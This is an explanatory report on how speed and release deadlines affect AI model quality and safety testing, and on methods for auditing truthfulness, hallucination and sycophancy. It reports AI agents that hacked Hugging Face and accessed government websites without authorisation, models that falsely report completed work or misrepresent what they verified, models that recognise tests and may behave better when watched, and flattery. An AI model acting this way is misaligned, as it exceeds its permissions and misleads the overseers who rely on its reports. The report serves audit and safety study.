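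A drop of 3% on one test is small, and it may not be what users noticed. But it shows that a team can test for weeks and still miss a loss that appears only in tests it didn't run. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to these instructions, and check the effect of each line. It also says it will release changes that might make the model less capable gradually, after a longer trial period, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public. These measures address the bug and the word limits better than they address the choice of medium effort, which was based on a correct test result.

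All three changes made the assistant worse at coding. Anthropic doesn't report that the assistant made more false claims, such as saying that a program worked when it didn't. The case is evidence that pursuing shorter waits and lower costs can reduce quality, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty. The account is the company's own, though it is unusually detailed and self-critical.

### Why users seemed to want opposite things

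According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's free users preferred speed. Claude Code's users told Anthropic that they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. The two groups probably differ because they use the products differently. Someone who wants a recipe gains little from having the model think for a minute, while a programmer who gets bad code may lose an afternoon fixing it.

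The companies also learned about these preferences in different ways. WIRED's source cited daily active users, which track whether people leave but not what they think of the answers. Anthropic acted on complaints, which come from people who care enough to write and may not represent the rest. Neither company has published a trial in which the same people tried both settings and someone checked the answers.

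Default settings make it even harder to tell what people want. Before the router, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model. Anthropic added notices and a visible control to Claude Code so that people could return to high effort, yet most stayed on medium. If Anthropic had looked only at which setting people used, it could have concluded they were happy with medium. The low use of reasoning models among free ChatGPT users is equally weak evidence that they deliberately chose speed over accuracy.

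Casual users are not the only ones who want speed. OpenAI gave the same reason, that users prefer faster responses, when it cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model for people who want more than a quick reply.

The two groups also differed in how easily they could see what they had lost. A programmer soon discovers that an assistant has forgotten its own plan, but a free user who gets a wrong answer about medicine may notice only that it came quickly. Even if faster answers had harmed both groups equally, we would expect most complaints to come from programmers.

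## Do release deadlines shorten safety testing?

AI companies also compete to release new models sooner. Testing usually comes last, because a team can't fully test a model until training is finished. If training overruns and the launch date stays the same, the testers have less time.

Suppose a team has 12 weeks before a launch and plans to spend eight on training and four on testing. If training takes three weeks longer, only one week is left for testing. An overrun of less than 40% in training has then cut testing time by 75%.

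### Why shorter tests find fewer faults

If a fault appears in a fraction f of conversations, the chance that testers see it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. In the table, which uses invented numbers, testers read 5,000 conversations a week and recognise every fault they see. In the last column, software checks ten times as many conversations and detects faults just as well.

| How often the fault appears | Found by people in four weeks | Found by people in one week | Found by software in one week |
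|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 conversations | over 99% | 99% | over 99% |
| Once in 10,000 | 86% | 39% | 99% |
| Once in 100,000 | 18% | 5% | 39% |

Testers can find a chatbot's common faults almost as well when testing is cut to a week, but they will probably miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations. If the chatbot then has a million conversations a day, that fault will appear about 100 times a day.

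Engineers also need time to fix the problems testers find and to check that the fixes haven't caused new ones. If a serious fault turns up the day before launch, the company has to postpone, release something else or accept the risk.

### One week for GPT-4o

Testers compressed safety evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4o into a single week before its May 2024 launch, according to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

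A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests took a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, the team and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

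It is well established that testing was compressed into a week, because both sides agree on it. The fallback plan was a sensible precaution, because after a bad result OpenAI could have given up the newer version and kept the launch date. But the plan depended on the tests finding the problem in time. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them. The Post reports no dangerous fault that the tests missed, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

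William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and complained that safety had taken second place to products. Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI did not yet know when future models would meet its safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Held also promised more time for testing in future.

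### From months to days

Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its testers less time. Eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally have been given several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some tests lasted less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Testing had also become less thorough and less well resourced, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). These articles all summarise the same investigation, so they don't corroborate one another, but its eight sources make it harder to dismiss than the earlier report, which had three.

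The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the cut in testing time. OpenAI said in Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* that it spent more than six months "aligning" GPT-4 before release, which suggests part of that time went into improving the model's behaviour rather than testing it. Some later releases were smaller changes to existing models and may have needed less testing.

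Even so, the longer period seems to have been useful. Testers found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). A test lasting a few days might have missed them. Long tests are most valuable for finding problems that nobody has seen before, because once testers know about a capability, they can look for it directly in the next model and may find it in an afternoon.

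OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", as quoted by Outsource Accelerator. The last column of the table shows why this could be true, since software that checks ten times as many conversations in a week finds more faults than people do in four. But if the software recognises only one in ten of the faults it encounters, it does no better than people reading for a week. It may also miss kinds of fault that nobody has told it to look for.

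Teams can also save time by starting tests before training ends, on an intermediate version of the model called a checkpoint. A former technical employee called it bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development*. That is somewhat reassuring, but small changes can matter, as they did in the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flattering.

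Some tests are hard to shorten. To learn what a determined attacker could do with a model, testers can fine-tune it (train it further) on a dangerous task and measure how much it improves. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini mentioned such a result in biology only for GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI said it followed best practice on fine-tuning and documented its work openly. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

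### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the best evidence that release deadlines don't always take priority over safety. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the software company Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might be capable of cyberattacks serious enough to reach the "Critical" level in its framework. It paused some of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

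OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the isolated environments in which it trains models and to monitor more of their activity. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI said its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it was evidently willing to lose time for safety.

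It is less clear whether OpenAI would have paused training without the Hugging Face attack. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level, so it had a reason to stop even without the attack. But OpenAI said the attack had shown how urgent the work was, and it immediately paused some uses of its models in response. Outsiders can't separate the effects of the two events because they happened so close together.

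In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It then stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Days later, it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

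According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. By the end of the month, however, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after safety failures of its own. Halting an evaluation can prevent an accident during the test, but it also delays the findings. The halt therefore makes the release safer only if the company waits to launch until the evaluation is complete.

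A two-week pause in training also leaves testers two weeks less with the finished model if OpenAI keeps the launch date. On 18 August, many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still paused, though OpenAI was moving safety work to the more secure environments first. It began releasing Astra 16 days later, on 3 September. The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to delay development, but not that testers had more time before release.

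OpenAI has also delayed a launch when no accident had occurred. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* that Altman postponed a model due the following week because it needed more safety tests. The company planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so that anyone could download and run it. OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to wait because it can't recall copies of a model from other people's computers, whereas it can withdraw a faulty ChatGPT update within days.

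AI companies can also face outside pressure to slow a release. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that, because of security concerns, the government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer.

AI companies can put caution ahead of a schedule without an accident prompting them, but the largest pauses in 2026 came after one. Permanent rules could make such pauses less dependent on accidents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on the company's most advanced models could continue. By 23 October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger defences for resuming that training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18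 November, says that a model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage, and that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

This is a more direct claim about releases than anything OpenAI said in August, but the company doesn't say how much releases have slowed. A rule also doesn't guarantee enough time for testing, since OpenAI already had a framework when it tested GPT-4o in a week.

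### What departing staff said

While OpenAI was introducing these rules, former employee David Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

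Robinson gave his name and had seen many launches, so his criticism is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint about a single launch. OpenAI's reply doesn't fully address it, because a company could hold back its most dangerous models and still rush the others. But the published account of his criticism includes no testing times, so it doesn't establish that testing became shorter after 2025.

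The dispute over three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired at the start of October offers even less evidence about deadlines. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, saying they lost their jobs for "prioritising safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". Another, Jasmine Wang, said that AI development was moving too fast. But their specific complaints were about retaliation, access for outside evaluators and new model designs that might be harder to monitor. They did not allege that OpenAI had shortened a particular test.

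OpenAI denies firing them for raising concerns. It told NPR that they had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, says the firings followed an investigation into a suspected leak about model designs. Investigators found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher. All three deny sharing confidential information and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Without evidence of what they mishandled, if anything, outsiders can't judge whose account is right.

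The firings could still affect what the public learns about testing. The third researcher, Tomek Korbak, said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. If he is right, the next team given only a week for testing may be less likely to tell anyone.

### Why nobody can compare testing times

Most of what the public knows about shortened tests comes from staff and outside testers. People who think a schedule is reckless have more reason to call a reporter than those who think it is reasonable, so their accounts may make rushed testing seem more common than it is. Fear of being fired has the opposite effect, because it keeps some staff quiet. The accounts also come mainly from OpenAI, and mostly concern tests for dangerous capabilities rather than for false answers. They can't show whether OpenAI tests less than its competitors, or whether tight deadlines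 have made its models less truthful.

No company publishes its testing time for each release in a form that others could compare. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) argues that companies left to police themselves share only what they want to. Outside evaluators may help, but their access is limited. OpenAI ran a trial in which researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

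The number of days spent on testing would not be enough to compare companies, because one might count automated tests of an early checkpoint while another counts only expert tests of the final model. A useful record would include the version tested, the hours people and software spent on it, and when testers found each serious fault. If they were still finding new faults on the last day, they would probably have found more with another week. The company would have a much better case for launching on time if testers had found no new faults for a month.

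## How can truthfulness be audited and hallucinations counted?

Extra testing time helps reduce false answers only if somebody counts them. These counts can easily be misleading because they depend on which conversations the auditors choose, what counts as a single error, and how often the checker is wrong. In a careful audit, the auditors sample conversations, split the answers into claims, check each claim against evidence, have people recheck some of the verdicts, and report the error rate with a margin of uncertainty.

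### Choosing the conversations

Auditors can start with a random sample of user prompts, with names and other personal details removed. A new version of a model has no users yet, so auditors give it old prompts and check its answers. This estimates how often people would get a false answer in ordinary use. But many requests, such as rewriting an email, involve few facts, so auditors may read hundreds of answers to find a handful of errors.

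OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, describes a test on harder material, using ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measured how often Astra's answers contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI warns that error rates in this test are much higher than in ordinary use.

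Flagged conversations leave out errors that no user noticed, and satisfaction scores miss those errors too. A model could therefore improve on this test while producing more falsehoods that users believe. The sample also tends to favour new models, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5*, because it consists of cases where an older model failed. Suppose two models each err independently on 10% of questions. On the questions the older model got wrong, its error rate would be 100% and the newer model's about 10%, although they are equally accurate overall. The bias is smaller if the flagged answers came from models older than both.

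Auditors can also simulate a model's release. For its GPT-5.6 report in July, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the next answer, and used automated judges to look for misbehaviour. Concealed uncertainty was 10% less common than with GPT-5.5, and false reports of completed work were about 30% less common.

OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with the model's actual behaviour. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations cancels some of this error, but OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm for each kind of behaviour and didn't correct for testing many kinds. The 10% drop in concealed uncertainty is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

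### From answers to verified errors

The auditors next split each answer into claims they can check separately. The sentence "Six countries signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957, and it took effect the next year" contains three claims: how many countries signed, when they signed, and when the treaty took effect. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the last becomes "The Treaty of Rome took effect in 1958."

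This stage excludes opinions and suggestions. It also misses misleading omissions, such as when an answer correctly describes a medicine's benefits but doesn't mention that the medicine is dangerous in pregnancy. To find such omissions, auditors also have to judge each answer as a whole.

An automated checker, usually another language model, then looks for evidence about each claim. Checking every claim by hand would be slow and expensive, since a person might need several minutes for each one. According to Aigazine, OpenAI used a model with web access to grade GPT-5.2's answers to thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. The checker should mark a claim as unresolved if the evidence doesn't settle it. If auditors counted unresolved claims as true, a model could improve its score by making claims that nobody can check. Auditors should also separate major errors, such as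 a wrong dose, from minor ones, such as a wrong middle initial.

People then recheck a random sample of the checker's verdicts. The sample should include claims the checker accepted as well as those it rejected, because rechecking only the rejected ones reveals false alarms but no missed errors. The people rechecking shouldn't know the checker's verdict or which version wrote the answer, since either could influence them.

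Human reviewers disagree too. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ChatGPT led by Princeton University researchers, two research assistants graded every reply for behaviour such as flattery. Their grades for particular behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, and each assistant agreed more closely with an automated grader than with the other assistant. We expect better agreement about dates and doses than about flattery, but a single reviewer's opinion still isn't enough to establish how often a checker errs. Auditors can have two people judge each rechecked claim and ask a third to settle disagreements.

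### Errors per claim and per answer

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 9.6% of the model's claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. It also reported 44% fewer answers with at least one major error. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) concluded that roughly one in ten responses could contain hallucinations, but this treats the error rate for claims as the rate for answers. If an answer contains ten claims and each has an independent 9.6% chance of being wrong, the answer has a 64% chance of containing an error. Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so the actual share of answers with errors is probably lower.

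Later figures, which Aigazine attributes to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 report, include both rates for three reasoning models.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than the model it replaced, so a newer version isn't necessarily more truthful. These figures come from a different test than the 9.6%, so the two can't be compared to measure progress.

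The share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain an error can change by very different amounts. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.5 makes more claims in each answer. The 23% probably means that each claim was 23% less likely to be wrong, because if more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct, a 23% increase would take the share above 100%.

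If GPT-5.4 made ten claims per answer and 5% of them were wrong, about 40% of its answers would contain an error. If GPT-5.5 reduced the error rate per claim to 3.85%, it would have to make between 12 and 13 claims per answer for the share of answers with an error to fall by only 3%. Users would get more correct information but almost as many answers with errors. Which figure matters more depends on how the answers are used. Someone who copies a whole answer into a report needs every claim to be right, while someone looking for ideas may not mind checking a few. An audit should report both the error rate per claim and the share of answers that contain an error.

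### How many answers an audit needs

If auditors find errors in 20 of 500 answers, they estimate an error rate of 4%. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 6.1%. If a new version has errors in 15 of 500 answers, the apparent one-quarter drop could easily be luck.

To compare two versions, the auditors need roughly this many answers from each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

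Here p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates. The constant 7.85 assumes the conventional 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (80% power). For rates of 4% and 3%, the numerator is 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0291), or about 0.53. Dividing by 0.01² gives about 5,300 answers per version.

| Error rates to tell apart | Answers needed from each version |
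|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | about 1,100 |
| 4% and 3% | about 5,300 |
| 4% and 3.5% | about 22,700 |

Detecting a difference in error rates half as large requires checking roughly four times as many answers. A team that checks 500 answers before each release can detect a large rise in the error rate but not a gradual one, so the rate could double over several releases without any single comparison revealing the increase.

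The auditors need fewer prompts if they give both versions the same ones. Suppose both versions fail on 2.5% of prompts, only the old one fails on another 1.5%, and only the new one on a further 0.5%. The failure rates are still 4% and 3%, but about 1,600 prompts are enough, because questions that are hard for both versions no longer add noise to the comparison.

Counting claims instead of answers adds less information than the number of claims suggests, because one mistaken assumption can make several claims in the same answer wrong. If 5,300 answers contain ten claims each, auditors have 53,000 verdicts. But if the correlation between errors in the same answer is 0.2, those verdicts provide only as much information as about 19,000 independent ones. A confidence interval that treats all 53,000 as independent will be too narrow.

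### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Suppose 3.4% of answers contain an error, and the checker catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the sound answers. It correctly flags about 3.1% of all answers (0.9 × 3.4%) and mistakenly flags another 2.9% (0.03 × 96.6%). The reported error rate is therefore about 6%, and almost half of the flagged answers are false alarms. Because sound answers are so much more common than faulty ones, even a low rate of false alarms greatly inflates the count.

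If the auditors know both of the checker's error rates, they can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (6 − 3) / (90 − 3), or about 3.4%. But the result is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the checker flagged 4% of sound answers and the auditors believed it was 3%, they would report 3.4% when the true rate was about 2.3%. People have to recheck about 1,100 sound answers to measure a false alarm rate of 3% to within one percentage point.

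An imperfect checker also makes versions harder to compare. With this checker, true rates of 4% and 3% become reported rates of about 6.5% and 5.6%. The difference is smaller and noisier, so the auditors need about 11,800 answers per version instead of 5,300.

False alarms matter most for rare faults. In its GPT-5.6 simulation, OpenAI played down signs of an increase in fabricated facts, partly because fabrications were very rare overall and partly because the judge for that category was less precise. An imprecise judge is a legitimate reason for doubt, but a team that can't confirm an increase because its judge is unreliable can't rule one out either.

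### Why tests reward guessing

Auditors look at answers to users' questions, but AI companies also compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the way most benchmarks are scored encourages false answers. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's expected score. Even a model that is only 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a school exam in which students lose nothing by filling in every blank. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give some, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know"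 may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The one that guesses will score higher on almost every public benchmark, so a team that trains and selects models to do well on these tests will favour guessing. Adding a separate hallucination test does little to change this if dozens of other tests still reward guessing.

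Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with a test in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their proposal is to tell the model in the test instructions how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects this score from answering:

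p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t, so the model does best by answering only then. The penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), which is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper lists 2.

The table compares two hypothetical models on 100 questions. One answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The other gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 35.

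| Scoring rule | Model that always answers | Model that sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 60 | 55 |
| Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 20 | 45 |
| Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −60 | 25 |
| Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) | −300 | −35 |

By abstaining on 35 questions, the second model gives up 5 right answers and avoids 30 wrong ones. It scores higher than the first model at any threshold above about 14%. But at a threshold of 90% it scores below zero, because only 85% of its answers are right. A model that followed the instruction well would abstain more often as the threshold rose. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and auditors can test for it by running the same questions with different thresholds.

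The penalty for wrong answers can also change how a real model is judged. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 60.1% of the difficult questions in a set called 100Q-Hard correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. If it got the other 27% wrong, its score would be 33 with a penalty of 1 and −21 with a penalty of 3. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, got only 41% right. A company reporting accuracy alone could fairly call this great progress, while a hospital that needs a high threshold might still find the model too willing to answer.

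### Objections to the penalty

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody knows the right threshold. Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the likely harm, since a wrong drug dose could do more harm than a wrong film date. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question and the person asking. They argue that an arbitrary threshold is acceptable as long as the instructions state it, because the same rule then applies to every model.

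That works for a test, but users rarely say how confident they want a chatbot to be. A model might learn to abstain when the instructions mention a penalty and keep guessing the rest of the time. Good scores under this rule would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary conversations, so auditors would still have to check those separately.

The rule also has only three categories, for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. "I think it was 1957, but I'm not certain" is more useful than "I don't know" and more honest than a bare date, but it is scored in the same way as the bare date. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their method doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones either. The method is easiest to apply to questions with a single short answer, and harder to apply to a biography, which may contain fifty claims.

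A more basic objection is that the argument is mostly theoretical. Kalai and colleagues prove that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing and show that such scoring is common. But they don't compare otherwise identical models trained with and without it, so they can't show how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmarks. Companies also train on other signals, some of which may matter more.

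*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to one such signal, the reward models that companies use in training. If a reward model scores long, confident answers above accurate ones, the trained model will tend to produce detailed fabrications. Correcting benchmark scores wouldn't remove this effect, which would add to any effect of the benchmarks. A team would also have to check whether its reward model scores a well-founded "I don't know" below a confident guess.

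### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

A model can do well on one kind of truthfulness test and badly on another. Accuracy tests, which compare answers with the truth, include SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions that Google derived from an OpenAI test, and AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically relevant fields. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly on the first and 70.8% on the second. AA-Omniscience also has an index that subtracts a point for each wrong answer but nothing for an abstention. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with its threshold set at 50%. Researchers usually run accuracy tests without web search, so the results reflect what a model remembers more than what a chatbot with search would tell its users.

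Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. A model that cannot distinguish true claims from false ones can still be calibrated if it assigns 50% confidence to every claim and half are true. In OpenAI's own tests, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The result is old, but it suggests that training can leave a model less able to signal doubt.

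Good calibration doesn't prevent false answers either. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala showed that a model trained only to predict text will state some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. In the later paper's example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect such a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could use to work them out. This applies to models before further training. A program could avoid hallucination entirely by answering from a database and otherwise saying "I don't know".

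Honesty tests need some evidence of what the model had reason to believe. In MASK, a 2025 benchmark, researchers first ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. A second answer that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, even if the belief was wrong. The researchers found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

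Another approach is to test the claims a model makes about its own work, which are easy to check. In one OpenAI test, the model received a task that needed a web search, but the search tool wasn't working. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a set of coding tasks, Sol misrepresented what it had done or verified about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran them without the standard instructions that discourage it. The results are good evidence that Astra is more honest than its predecessor in these situations, but they don't show how often either model is dishonest in everyday use.

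### Problems with measuring sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to test because researchers have to separate flattery from reasonable adaptation. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed the methods in use and found five:

- **Personas:** the prompt describes the user, and researchers see whether the answer shifts towards that person's likely views. But changing an explanation to suit a doctor or a child may simply be helpful.
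- **Challenges:** the user asks "Are you sure?" and researchers count how often the model abandons a right answer. A model may give way because its knowledge is shaky, not because it wants to please.
- **Misleading words:** the prompt contains terms that point to a wrong answer. This has the same problem, and real users seldom write such prompts.
- **Misleading descriptions of images:** the text contradicts the picture. A model may fail because it can't interpret the picture well.
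- **Automated judges:** another language model labels the answers, and may have biases of its own.

Two tests of "sycophancy" can therefore measure different faults and rank the same models differently. Batzner and colleagues also object that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. They suggest a term such as "agreeableness bias" for studies that don't measure this perception.

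The point about terms is fair, but people's perceptions can't be the whole standard. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues didn't seem to recognise flattery, and if sycophancy were only what users recognise, the most successful flattery wouldn't count. A better test would vary what the user hopes to hear while keeping the facts the same, and check whether the answer becomes less accurate or drops a necessary correction, the loss that Li and colleagues' definition requires. Asking people how they perceive the answer is useful as a separate measurement, because it shows which kinds of flattery user ratings will miss.

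Audits also need to test long conversations, not just single answers. In the Princeton audit, Kirgis and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations in which another model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end, when the simulated user was likely to need it more. ChatGPT-5 showed only about a third as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply.

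### What an audit can still get wrong

Experts disagree about whether some claims are true. Historians may differ about how many people died in a war, and doctors about whether a treatment works. If 1% of a model's claims are clearly false and experts dispute another 2%, the reported error rate could be from 1% to 3%, depending on the auditors' rules. Auditors can avoid this ambiguity by reporting disputed claims separately. These claims still belong in a truthfulness audit, because a model that presents one side of an open dispute as settled is overconfident even if that side turns out to be right.

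An automated checker may share the model's mistakes, especially if the same company built both from similar data. If the model produces 100 false claims and the checker is also inclined to treat 40 of them as true, it will miss those 40 unless it finds evidence that changes its verdict. A company could test its checker on planted errors, such as altered dates, find that it catches 90% of them, and never notice this problem. The people who recheck verdicts should therefore work with errors the model made on its own, and use evidence that neither the model nor the checker supplied. A checker built on another company's model may also help, though models from different companies are often trained on the same websites.

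Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding tasks with several models and read the reasoning the models wrote before acting. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 8.83% of tasks. The rate was 4.76% for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.75% in the original staff sessions. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an audit will make it look more honest than it is.

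GPT-6 Sol had 36% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks. To check whether models' suspicion that they were being tested explained this, OpenAI removed every task in which any of the three models had mentioned a test. The difference was still about 37%, so openly stated suspicion is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the method can't detect suspicion that a model doesn't write down. That is a particular concern with Astra, because in another test it followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning much more often than earlier models did.

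Finally, auditors may not be testing the product people use. Researchers usually reach a model through its programming interface, or API, which lets software send thousands of prompts automatically. Users get the chat product, which can have different instructions and filters. According to OpenAI's documentation, the two API models in the Princeton audit are meant to let researchers evaluate the models in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues therefore ran 14 scenarios on each model through both the API and ChatGPT, pasting the messages into ChatGPT by hand.

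ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat product, and it suggested outside help a fortieth as often. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so it looked safer through the API than it was in the chat product. Auditors therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results.

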